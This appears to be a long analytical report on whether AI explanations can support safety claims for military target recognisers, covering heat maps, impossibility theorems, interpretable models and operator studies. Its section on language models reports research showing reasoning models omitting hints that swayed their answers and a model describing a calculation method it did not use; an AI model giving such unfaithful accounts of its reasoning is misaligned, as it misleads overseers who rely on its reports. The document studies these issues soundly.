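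Explanation methods often disagree with one another. *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (2023) reviews this study and similar ones, which together covered more than 50 methods and data from criminal justice, healthcare and education. It describes the disagreement as strong and systematic. It adds that most explanations come with no measure of confidence, and that some methods can give vastly different results with a different random seed.

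Disagreement does not prove that either method is wrong, because the two may be designed to explain different things. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) therefore proposes comparing only methods with the same goal. It counts an explanation as robust if such methods agree about the same model and give distinct explanations for distinct models. The outlines that survived scrambling would fail the second requirement, however well they agreed with one another. This standard can still miss errors, since several methods that all fill missing patches with black could make the same mistake.

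Artificial data allow a better check, because the experimenter knows the correct explanation in advance. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) used such data to test five explanation methods. Correlation between features affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did, and quality fell as the number of features grew, especially for LIME. Both findings count against explanations of image models, because images have many pixels and neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The features of a launcher are also correlated, since it usually has both a long shape and a hot engine. A force that replaced LIME with a newer tool might therefore gain less than one that tested its existing tool on images in which the load and the engine were varied separately.

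### Explanations of radar recognisers

Bauer and colleagues applied nine explanation methods to six networks that recognise military ground vehicles in radar images, producing 54 maps per image. The networks had learned from simulated images and correctly identified between 87% and 94% of real ones. In the main example, the bright pixels mostly lay near the vehicle, but the maps differed considerably between methods. Maps made by covering small areas of the image in turn were sharp and centred on the target. Kernel SHAP's maps were noisy because its large square patches included both the vehicle and the surrounding ground. An analyst who saw only the Kernel SHAP map might mistake this noise for evidence that the network was relying on the background.

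The authors used the tools' default settings, as a busy project team might. They warn against judging a network from a few maps.

In May 2026, Buhrmester, Muench, Bulatov and Arens were more critical in *Evaluating Explainability in Safety-Critical ATR Systems*. According to PulseAugur's summary, *AI explainability methods insufficient for safety-critical systems, study finds*, they found that post-hoc methods for target recognition gave spurious explanations and were unstable when the input changed slightly. They concluded that such methods may be insufficient for high-stakes use, and called for explanations grounded in causes and in the physics of the sensor. The summary is machine-written and gives no error rates, so it supports the general finding but does not show how large the problems are.

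The word "spurious" also covers two faults. When a heat map highlights the ground, the explanation tool may be wrong, or it may be faithfully showing that the network wrongly learned to rely on the ground. Telling these apart requires evidence from outside the tool.

Shaya (2026) gathered evidence of this kind in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* by training networks on radar images with the vehicle blanked out. On MSTAR, the older dataset in which Li and colleagues had found networks relying on clutter, a network that saw only a thin frame of background still identified 73.3% of the vehicles, where guessing would give 10%. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger set of 40 civilian vehicle types, the figure was 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. An earlier study he cites had used heat maps to examine a network with 97.6% accuracy, and found that it relied on clutter for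 six of the ten MSTAR classes. Shaya's results make that finding much more credible, because they show that clutter alone is often enough to identify the vehicle.

These results don't show what a network trained on complete images uses, because a network trained without vehicles can only learn the background. Testing on new scenes gives better evidence. After training on two simple scenes, Shaya's network identified 22.8% of vehicles in three cluttered ones. A network given only the vehicle identified 30.8%, so the background had been reducing the first network's accuracy. He also tested SARATR-X, a model already pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It was no more accurate than an ordinary network on complete MSTAR images, so an accuracy table for those images would not have revealed that it was four to six percentage points more accurate on both datasets when the vehicle was removed.

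### What the theorems rule out

These tests concern particular models and tools, so better tools might still fix the problem. Mathematicians have therefore asked what any tool of a given type could achieve.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a set of limits in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). A simplified case with one feature shows the difficulty. Two recognisers give these invented scores for "missile launcher" as the truck's engine gets hotter than the road:

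| Engine heat above the road | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 °C (baseline) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 °C | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 20 °C (the real truck) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 25 °C | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both produce contributions that add up to the total rise in score from the baseline, so both methods assign engine heat 0.5 in both recognisers. A slightly hotter engine would raise A's score but lower B's, so an operator who read "engine heat: +0.5" could not tell which way the score would move.

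The theorems extend this to many features. They cover methods whose contributions add up in this way and which are also linear, meaning that the explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. For classes of models as flexible as neural networks, such methods can in the worst case do no better than random guessing at questions like the one about the hotter engine, though a method may still do well on a particular network. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that once someone has specified the question, running the model repeatedly can work better than a sophisticated explanation. In the example, an engineer would set the engine heat to 25 °C and read off the score.

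### When one explanation is informative

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an explanation reveals anything about the model beyond its output. A faithful explanation does not necessarily do so. For example, "The score is 0.9 because the model returned 0.9" is perfectly faithful but adds nothing to the output.

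Their definition starts with F, the class of functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows. Once the user sees the score for one input, only the functions that give that score remain (F_predict). Once the user also sees the explanation, only those that would produce both the score and the explanation remain (F_explain). The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first:

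R(F_explain) < R(F_predict), with R(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) × Σ σ(i) × f(x(i)) ]

R is the Rademacher complexity. To calculate it, one draws n inputs x(i) at random, assigns each a label σ(i) of +1 or −1 by coin toss, and finds the function in the class that best matches those labels. R is the average of how well that function matches the labels. (Strictly, the formula needs a supremum instead of a maximum.) A class that can match any random labels is so flexible that knowing the model belongs to it gives almost no information about how the model behaves on other inputs.

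A gradient explanation is highly informative if the user knows the model is a straight line, because the score and slope at one point determine the line completely. It is uninformative if the user knows only that the function is differentiable and bounded. The proof starts with the function that best matches the random labels while giving the right score for the truck. With probability one, none of the random inputs is exactly the truck image, so one can bend the function in a tiny neighbourhood of that image until its slope there equals the slope in the explanation, without changing its value at any random input. The function still matches the random labels as well as before, so the complexity has not fallen. The heat map would therefore be compatible with practically any behaviour on other images.

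Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, although it is harder to dismiss because it depends on the function over a much larger area. These trees can match the random labels inside regions so small that they barely affect the quantities SHAP averages.

The same paper gives conditions under which each method becomes informative:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
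| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The slope has a limit and cannot change too fast; or the slope has a limit and the explanation comes with a guaranteed region in which it changes slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth, given enough sample points |
| Counterfactual | Any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth; or the function has a known maximum slope and the user also sees the counterfactual's score; or no closer input has a different label |

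The search programs people actually use don't guarantee that no closer counterfactual exists, so they don't meet the last condition.

Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that an explanation is meant to account for one decision, not reveal the whole function. They answer that explanation programs themselves probe the model on other inputs. The objection still has some force, because an investigator who covers the truck's load and sees the score fall has learned something true about that image with those replacement pixels. The theorem matters when anyone uses the result to predict the label of the next truck. It also applies to large collections of heat maps, since uninformative explanations remain uninformative however many are combined. A contractor who offers 500 of them would also have to say something about how smooth or simple the network is, which few could do.

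### What a language model leaves out

Researchers can test the reasons written by a language model, such as one that plans convoys, by changing its input, much as they cover pixels in an image. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch. They then check whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentions the hint.

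*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a test of whether twelve reasoning models acknowledge hints that influence their answers. A hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, and the written reasoning acknowledged it in 7,161 of them (69.7%) and omitted it in the other 3,115. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged the hint most often, in 89.9% of cases, and Seed-1.6-Flash least often, in 39.7%. Models from the same developer also differed widely, so a ministry couldn't infer one model's rate from its predecessor's.

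The figures depend on the scoring method. The 69.7% comes from a language model acting as judge, while a separate two-stage procedure gave an average of 82.6%. The two-stage procedure raised OLMo-3-7B-Think from 56.9% to 80.2% and lowered the larger OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from 81.0% to 71.9%, which reversed their order. The models left out the hint in about three cases in ten according to the first method and about one in six according to the second.

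*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that these omissions do not establish unfaithfulness, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead the model to recall a relevant fact, and the written argument from that fact might then produce the answer. That reasoning would be incomplete but accurate. The paper's experiments used models with three to eight billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest systems.

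The distinction is sound, but it may not help the staff officer much. Suppose a request for a convoy plan includes a colonel's remark that the northern road looks best, and the model's reasons for choosing that road mention only bridges and fuel. Bridges and fuel may have influenced the choice, but the officer would still think that a second source had confirmed the colonel's view, when the model had partly copied it. Planted hints are also easy for researchers to look for. Nobody knows whether models leave out ordinary influences, such as the order in which a request lists the roads, more or less often than they leave out planted hints.

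### The argument from unbounded error

These findings support an argument about what a certifier may accept:

1. A certifier may credit evidence for a safety claim only if someone can put a bound on its error.
2. Current post-hoc methods carry no general bound on their error.
3. So a post-hoc explanation cannot by itself support a safety claim about a single output.

For the truck, such a claim might be that the operator can rely on this label because the network responded to a launch tube.

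The first premise matches how certifiers treat trials, where 3,000 runs without a failure support a stated failure rate. *The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay on AI assurance, applies the same approach to explanations, arguing that anyone who combines a powerful model with simple explanations has accepted some error and should document and bound it. The essay says that current British defence guidance does not acknowledge this choice, although the Defence AI Centre's February 2026 handbook requires model cards and calls for test evidence linked to specific risks.

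As stated, though, the premise is too strict. Certifiers accept hazard analyses and expert reviews even though nobody can state the chance that the analysts overlooked a hazard. They can do so because the rest of the safety case doesn't depend on any one of these documents. An approximate explanation could have a similar role. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) responds to critics who dismiss such explanations as rationalisations because they only approximate the model. Engineers constantly use simplified models and state the tolerance, so approximation alone is not a reason to reject a model in engineering. The premise does hold for evidence that has to support a claim by itself, and the conclusion requires only this narrower version. Developers can also make explanations misleading on purpose, which is another reason for a certifier not to accept one as the only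 support for a claim.

Some post-hoc explanations are formally related to the model. A gradient is the model's exact derivative, and a Shapley value follows exactly from the model's outputs once someone has chosen the values that replace missing features. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) therefore puts the second premise too strongly in claiming that post-hoc accounts have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind an output, and that their instability is a structural result of approximating a complex function with a simpler one. But neither method provides a limit on how wrong a person could be after drawing a conclusion from it.

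Sometimes that limit exists. If β is the fastest rate at which the model's slope can change, then for one feature such as engine heat:

| f(x) − [ f(x₀) + slope × (x − x₀) ] | ≤ (β / 2) × (x − x₀)²

Suppose the truck scores 0.9, the slope is 0.02 per degree and β is 0.001. For an engine 10 degrees cooler, the explanation predicts a score of 0.7 with an error of at most 0.05, so a weapon that engages anything above 0.85 would certainly not have fired. If β were 0.02 instead, the error could be as large as 1, and the explanation would be useless for predicting the cooler engine's score.

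This is essentially the reply based on stability guarantees, and it is correct where someone can establish β. In a typical recogniser, however, the layers replace negative sums with zero, so the slope jumps whenever a sum crosses zero and no finite β exists for the whole network. Between those jumps the network's raw total is exactly linear, and an engineer could try to calculate how far the linear region around the truck image extends. That region may be smaller than the camera's ordinary noise. Even a generous guarantee would only establish how the score responds to heat, not that the vehicle is a launcher.

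Simpler types of model allow firmer bounds. Günther and colleagues note that if a model only adds up separate contributions from each feature, SHAP recovers those contributions exactly, apart from a constant. They also conjecture, more broadly, that a model with useful explanations for every input must already be simple. If so, this reply gives up the black box, and the user could just as well read the model itself.

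A further result seems to rule out any general bound. According to *The Explainability Trilemma*, Rao proved in 2025 that an explanation simpler than the model must disagree with it on some input. As a partial answer, the essay suggests that such inputs may never occur in service. This could be reassuring for a medical scanner, but a military recogniser has an enemy who looks for unusual inputs, and the essay lists deliberate manipulation among the things that would invalidate the assumption.

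Still, a project team could measure an explanation's error within the operational design domain. It would first turn the explanation into a prediction, for example that covering the highlighted region will bring the launcher score below 0.5. If the prediction held on all of 3,000 independent images, the team could use the usual calculation to estimate a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 in similar conditions. I expect few heat maps would do so well, but any that did would deserve some credit.

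For the single truck, though, the engineer can take a shortcut by covering the highlighted region in that image and running the network again. The evidence is then the result of that run, and the engineer uses the heat map only to choose which region to cover.

Using explanations as leads in this way doesn't contradict the argument, because a lead can be wrong fairly often and still save time, provided that somebody checks it. Engineers need such leads because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes, test sets often share the training data's misleading patterns. In the radar research, for example, heat maps pointed to the clutter, and experiments that removed the vehicle or changed the scene then showed how much the clutter mattered.

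A search of this kind can also miss a fault. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) addresses the difficult case, in which nobody knows what to look for. Clutter is easy to spot on a heat map because it lies outside the vehicle. But if every launcher image in the training set came from a camera with slightly blurred optics, the blur would cover the whole image, and a heat map would give an engineer little reason to suspect it.

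An explanation that points to a possible fault also has no value if nobody investigates it. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to settle what explanations are for before they invent more methods, accepts that practitioners may find the tools useful, but reports that people often generate explanations and discard them without acting on them. A contract could address this by requiring the supplier to record each suspected fault, the experiment that tested it, and any resulting change to the model or its training data.

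## Models built to be understood, and inspection of a model's inner workings

Heat maps need so much checking because the network behind them is hard to understand. A project team could avoid part of that work by choosing a model whose computation a person can follow. If the task requires a neural network, researchers can look inside it for the parts that produce an output. Each option can support some safety claims that a heat map cannot, though neither clearly shows how a network turns raw pixels into a label.

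### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument for choosing a readable model comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. If a simple imitation agrees with a black box 90% of the time, it misrepresents the black box the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

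Even an imitation that always agrees with the original model may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret risk score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. The same mistake could happen with the truck. If every vehicle with desert paint stood on sand, an imitation based on sand would give the same answers as a recogniser based on paint.

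An opaque score is also hard to combine with other information. Suppose a patrol reports that a nearby quarry sends out long pipes by lorry. The analyst should trust the launcher label less, but cannot tell how far to lower the 0.9 score without knowing how much the load contributed to it.

COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each one, independently of the others, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). Rudin compares COMPAS with three rules that a program called CORELS learned from data. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from one Florida county, the rules and COMPAS had similar error rates.

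CORELS looks for the rule list f that minimises

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. Suppose analysts have measured 1,000 known vehicles and the program finds this list:

1. If the load is longer than 9 metres and the vehicle has at least four axles, label it a launcher.
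2. Otherwise, if it has stabilising jacks on the ground, label it a launcher.
3. Otherwise, label it a truck.

The last line is only a default, so the list has two rules. If it gets 40 vehicles wrong, its total is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. A third rule about engine heat that cut the errors to 34 would raise the total to 0.034 + 0.03 = 0.064, so the program would leave it out.

This list would still mislabel a four-axle truck with a 10-metre load. But an investigator could see the cause at once, and would know that the list mislabels every truck with at least four axles and a load over 9 metres.

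### Whether accuracy has to suffer

DARPA's 2016 programme assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the least explainable. Rudin calls this a myth for tabular data, where each column already means something, such as an age or an axle count. In her work on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped her team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved predictions more than changing the algorithm would have. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, readable models did as well as black boxes with explanations attached.

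She also gives a reason to expect this. Finite data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and the larger that set is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This argument makes it worthwhile to search for a simple model, but does not guarantee finding one.

In defence, her case seems strongest for software that predicts equipment failures or ranks possible targets from tables of reports. Accuracy is easy to compare for equipment because it is clear whether a pump has failed. When software ranks people, the army may never learn which entries were wrong, so a readable list could look authoritative even if it were no more accurate than a black box's.

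Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box should at least have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A ministry could write this requirement into a contract. The requirement would fit JSP 936, which already requires a recorded argument for using AI in major and higher-risk systems.

Her answer to companies that keep models secret so that people cannot game them does not carry over to war. She argues that gaming a well-designed score would mean real improvement, as when borrowers become more creditworthy. But an enemy who hides a launch tube under a tarpaulin hasn't made the launcher any less dangerous. A force would therefore have to keep its rule list from the enemy while showing it to certifiers and operators.

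It is harder to build an understandable model for images. The rule list above worked because somebody had measured loads and counted axles. A rule about one pixel would be short but useless, because the vehicle appears in a different place in each picture.

Rudin accepts that deep learning brings large gains in computer vision, and her interpretable alternative for vision is also a neural network. During training, it picks out parts of training images as prototypes, such as a typical blue jay's head. It then compares parts of a new image with the prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to score each label. These similarities determine the label, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards.

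She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, though harder to train. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because she took part in the research and her example uses clear photographs of birds, whereas a launcher may cover only a few dozen pixels of an infrared image. The network also learned its own measure of similarity, so an analyst can see that it matched the truck's load to a prototype launch tube, but not what made the two score as similar.

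### The truck in a concept model

A concept bottleneck model puts readable quantities in the middle. A first network estimates how likely it is that certain named things are present, and a simple final stage computes the label from those estimates alone. For the truck, the final stage might be:

z = −2 + 4 × tube + 2 × jacks + 1 × axles

The value z is the raw total for "launcher" minus the raw total for "truck". Suppose the first network gives 0.9 for a launch tube, 0.1 for jacks on the ground and 0.4 for four or more axles. Then z = −2 + 3.6 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 2.2, which converts to a score of 0.9.

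The analyst can now see that the label depends almost entirely on the tube. If a second photograph shows that the tube is a bundle of pipes, the analyst can set that concept to 0. The total then falls to −1.4 and the score to about 0.2. These are the model's actual outputs after the correction, so the analyst does not have to approximate its response or choose what to fill in for missing pixels.

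It is still unclear how the first network arrives at 0.9 for the tube. If every tube in the training images stood on sand, that network may have learned to call sand a tube, and the display would show "tube" without revealing the error. Training both stages together can make this worse, because the network may raise its tube estimate slightly on desert ground if that improves the final label. Engineers therefore have to test each concept separately, for instance with tubes on grass and pipes on sand. Someone also has to mark tubes, jacks and axles in thousands of training images.

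### Explicit rules over learned perception

Other systems, such as DeepProbLog, apply logical rules to a neural network's estimates. In DeepProbLog, the network supplies probabilities for basic facts, and the rules combine them into the probability of a conclusion. Training passes errors in the conclusion back through the rules to adjust the network's weights. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, cites DeepProbLog as evidence that learning and logic can work together. One possible use is in a "kill web", a network linking sensors and weapons, where a built-in rule would forbid choosing a target too close to a school bus.

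Suppose the system proposes a target only if the vehicle is a launcher and no bus is near it. If the two facts are independent:

P(target) = P(launcher) × (1 − P(bus nearby))

With 0.9 for the launcher and 0.3 for the bus, the result is 0.63, so a weapon with a threshold of 0.85 would not fire.

The formula also sets a provable limit on P(target). Because P(launcher) cannot exceed 1, P(target) cannot exceed 1 − P(bus nearby). If the network's estimate of P(bus nearby) is above 0.15, P(target) must be below 0.85. This holds for every possible image, including those nobody has tested. Trials would be needed only to confirm that the installed software follows the formula.

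But the proof concerns the network's estimate of whether a bus is present, and dust may hide a real bus. If the network then puts the probability of a bus at 0.01, the result is 0.891 and the weapon fires, as its rule allows. Only trials with real buses in dust could show how often that would happen.

Language models are harder to replace with interpretable models. Leonelli objects that Rudin wrote when people could still choose between a black box and an interpretable model, and that language models have removed that choice in many fields. He proposes using a language model to read documents and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities linking them, to do the reasoning. For the convoy plan, experts would choose variables such as the state of each bridge and recent attacks on each road. The language model would fill them in from reports, and the Bayesian network would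 calculate the probability of the convoy getting through on each road. The staff officer could change "bridge intact" to "bridge damaged" and see how the probabilities change.

If two of the language model's readings contradict each other, the Bayesian network has the model repeat the reading. This check would not catch a consistent mistake, for example if the model read an old report on the bridge and missed yesterday's. Leonelli describes this step from language to variables as unsolved and illustrates his design with a case about welfare benefits. The design is still a proposal, without a measured error rate.

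### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts work together to produce its outputs. Its findings are, strictly, still post-hoc explanations. Unlike with LIME or SHAP, researchers measure and alter the network's intermediate results as well as its input.

A single internal number is usually hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. One method, the sparse autoencoder, therefore looks for patterns across many of these numbers. Let a be the list of numbers that one layer produces for an image. A second, smaller program learns a large stock of patterns d(k), called features, and for each image a strength f(k) for each feature, by minimising:

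‖ a − Σ f(k) × d(k) ‖² + λ × Σ f(k), with every f(k) at least 0

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the layer. The second pushes most strengths to zero, so each image uses only a few features.

An engineer could then collect the images in which, say, feature 812 is strongest. If nearly all of them show bright sand, the engineer can guess that the feature represents bright sand, and test the guess by subtracting f(812) × d(812) from the layer's numbers for the truck and running the rest of the network. Suppose the launcher's lead falls from 2.2 to 0.4. The score then drops from 0.9 to 0.6, so the feature was raising it.

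This can reveal faults that a heat map would miss. For example, the model could have a separate feature for slight blur from one camera. The experiment shares a weakness with covering pixels, though, because subtracting a feature may leave the layer in a state that no real image would produce.

The larger difficulty is that the features do not reconstruct a layer completely. Even if they account for 95% of its variation, the launcher label might depend mainly on the other 5%, because the first term measures how well the features reproduce the layer's numbers, regardless of which numbers matter for the label.

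Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied a related method to a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal step that represented Texas. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. They also examined how the model added 36 and 59, and found that one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, however, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. A staff officer who reads a model's reasons for choosing the northern road could likewise be reading a fluent account that differs from the computation.

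They obtained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only part of the mechanism. Haiku was also one of Anthropic's smaller models. This success rate is high enough to be useful for research and finding faults, but too low to support a guarantee about what a model will never do.

British rules would let a contractor offer such findings, because Defence Standard 00-056 does not prescribe how to argue that a system is safe. A certifier could reasonably credit the result for feature 812, which another laboratory could repeat, but should not accept a claim that the network contains no other harmful feature. Afroogh and colleagues warn that a mechanistic account may be complex. For certification, they prefer that qualified experts check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes.

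The table applies these points to the truck recogniser. A post-hoc heat map could not establish any of the claims by itself.

| Claim | Readable final stage or rules | Inspection of internal features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label follows from these concept values by these exact steps | Yes | No, unless the features account for the whole computation |
| The weapon never fires if the network puts the chance of a nearby bus above 0.15 | Yes, by proof, if the installed software follows the rule | No |
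| A particular internal feature raised this truck's score | Only for the named concepts | Yes, by experiment, with the caveat about unnatural states |
| The "tube" estimate responds to tubes and not to sand | No; it needs separate tests | Partly, if engineers find a sand feature that feeds it |
| The model calls fewer than 1 truck in 10,000 a launcher | No; it needs trials | No; it needs trials |

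### DARPA's programmes on provable AI

DARPA has moved towards systems that combine learning with logic, and in 2023 it selected teams for its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme (DARPA, *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions*, 2023). One practical reason, according to the programme page, DARPA's *ANSR*, is that engineers can repair a learned model only by retraining it, which may not remove the defect. Retraining the recogniser on more pictures of trucks with long loads might not correct its errors, whereas an engineer can predict the effects of changing 9 metres to 12 in a rule list. A monitor that switches to a safe fallback can keep an unreliable model from doing harm, but the mission fails if it switches too often.

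DARPA opened its CLARA programme to proposals in February 2026. It criticises the usual practice of tacking reasoning tools onto a language model, and aims to have the two built together from the start. Grosof, the programme manager, defines assurance as verifiability with strong explainability. Teams must produce systems that automatically supply proofs for their outputs and have error rates no worse than those of the best existing methods. In the first phase, each team must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning. In the second, it must add another kind of machine learning.

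This is difficult because a general probability distribution over 600 yes-or-no statements needs about 2^600 numbers, more than 10^180. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 × 2^10 = 61,440 numbers are enough. A computer can handle that easily, but any proof then depends on the groups being independent. Dust that hides a bus may also blur the outline of a launcher, so the multiplication in the bus rule could be wrong.

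DARPA (2026) set 22 June 2026 as the target date for starting CLARA. Under Grosof's schedule, the first phase lasts 15 months and would end around September 2027. His example of rules that non-experts can read comes from a 2015 banking pilot, and a system that has to recognise vehicles will be a harder test.

DARPA's *AIQ* describes another programme, which seeks guarantees about models that stay opaque, using mathematics that would establish when a generative model's abilities will or will not appear. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a keynote on the programme's first year, Shafto says there is essentially no way at present to guarantee or even predict a model's performance in deployment. That is fair for conditions nobody has sampled, but a little too strong for a recogniser used in the same conditions as its trials, where 30,000 runs without an error do support a bound on its error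 rate.

The White House's AI Action Plan, as quoted by Breaking Defense, says that technologists often cannot explain why a language model produced a specific output, and that this makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake. Interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, is one of three research areas in DARPA's AI Forge programme, along with control of AI systems and resistance to attack (DARPA, 2026). DARPA intends to fund research on questions specific to national security that AI companies are not already pursuing. Its call for information drew nearly 130 responses.

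The Department of Defense is also paying for longer-term theory. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million university project to combine learning with rules. The researchers will test this combination on autonomous systems and emergency response.

It is less certain how well people will understand CLARA's proofs. The programme measures explainability by the form of the proofs, which must be hierarchical, detailed and written in a natural style of deduction. One prospective bidder asked whether logical proofs would be enough to demonstrate strong explainability to humans, or whether teams should plan for the ethics reviews required for experiments on people. DARPA replied in its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that only the independent evaluators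 might need such reviews. The teams that design the proofs may therefore never observe operators trying to use them.

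## Whether explanations improve operators' decisions

Few developers of explanation methods test them on people. Without such tests, an army could not support claim 7 in the truck recogniser's assurance case, which is that analysts catch wrong labels before anyone acts on them.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people.

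The true share is probably higher, because the search left out the common phrase "user study" and would have missed some well-known experiments. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five involved users. Many of the tests were also weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some experimenters only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable.

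### Trust and well-placed reliance

Asking people whether they like an explanation measures something closer to their trust in the system than to the quality of their decisions. Afroogh and colleagues define trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it. An operator may therefore follow a recogniser they distrust because there is no time to do anything else, or trust it but overrule it once after seeing pipes on the truck.

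Reliance is well placed if the operator accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. To measure it, researchers need both the share of right outputs that people accept and the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, raises the second share. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it, lowers the first.

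An invented example shows why one combined figure is not enough. A recogniser labels 1,000 vehicles as missile launchers, of which 900 are launchers and 100 are trucks. Without explanations, analysts accept 85% of the correct labels and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
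| Launchers accepted | 765 | 855 |
| Launchers rejected | 135 | 45 |
| Trucks accepted as launchers | 50 | 80 |
| Trucks rejected | 50 | 20 |
| Right decisions | 815 (81.5%) | 875 (87.5%) |

With explanations, the analysts are worse at telling good advice from bad, even though their accuracy has risen by six percentage points and one could truthfully report that explanations improved performance. The gap between their acceptance rates for good and bad advice has shrunk from 35 points to 15, and they now accept 80 trucks as launchers instead of 50. Accepting everything without looking would have scored 90%, better than in either condition, but would have put all 100 trucks on the target list.

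Whether the explanations did any good depends on what each mistake costs. Let S be the harm of attacking a truck and M the harm of leaving a launcher alone. The explanations add 30 mistakes of the first kind and remove 90 of the second, so the change in total harm is:

30 × S − 90 × M

This is positive whenever S is more than three times M. For film recommendations, both mistakes do about the same harm, and the explanations are worth having. When an accepted error leads to a strike, nobody can undo it, and the people in the truck may be civilians. A missed launcher can also kill people if it fires at a town an hour later, but the force may get another chance to find it. A commander could reasonably put the ratio of S to M well above three in one campaign and below three in another, and cannot tell which applies from accuracy figures alone.

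The gain in accuracy also depends on how often the recogniser is wrong. If w is the share of wrong recommendations, explanations change accuracy by:

0.10 × (1 − w) − 0.30 × w = 0.10 − 0.40 × w

When w is 0.10, this gives the six-point gain in the table. The gain disappears when w reaches 0.25, and above that the explanations lower accuracy. An enemy who learned to disguise trucks as launchers could raise w above 0.25 without any change to the software.

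### Experiments with explained advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the best-known experiment on this problem, addressed a weakness in earlier studies. Explanations had often raised people's accuracy, but in the eight studies the paper lists, the AI was much better at the task than the people. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI and its explanations, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have looked like an improvement.

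They therefore chose tasks and examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 online workers to either judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Screening left about 100 people in each condition. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually words that LIME had highlighted, and for logic questions it was a short written argument. Participants earned a bonus on the reviews if their accuracy was higher than they could reach by copying the AI.

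People did better when they saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. On beer reviews, their accuracy rose from 82% alone to 89% with this help, above the AI's own 84%. Adding explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy (88%). Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when it was wrong. With explanations, people were more willing to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

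Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the AI's answer improved people's performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw them and became more careful. If that is right, explanations are most dangerous where users cannot easily see the mistake. An analyst looking at a few dozen pixels of an infrared image may well be in that position.

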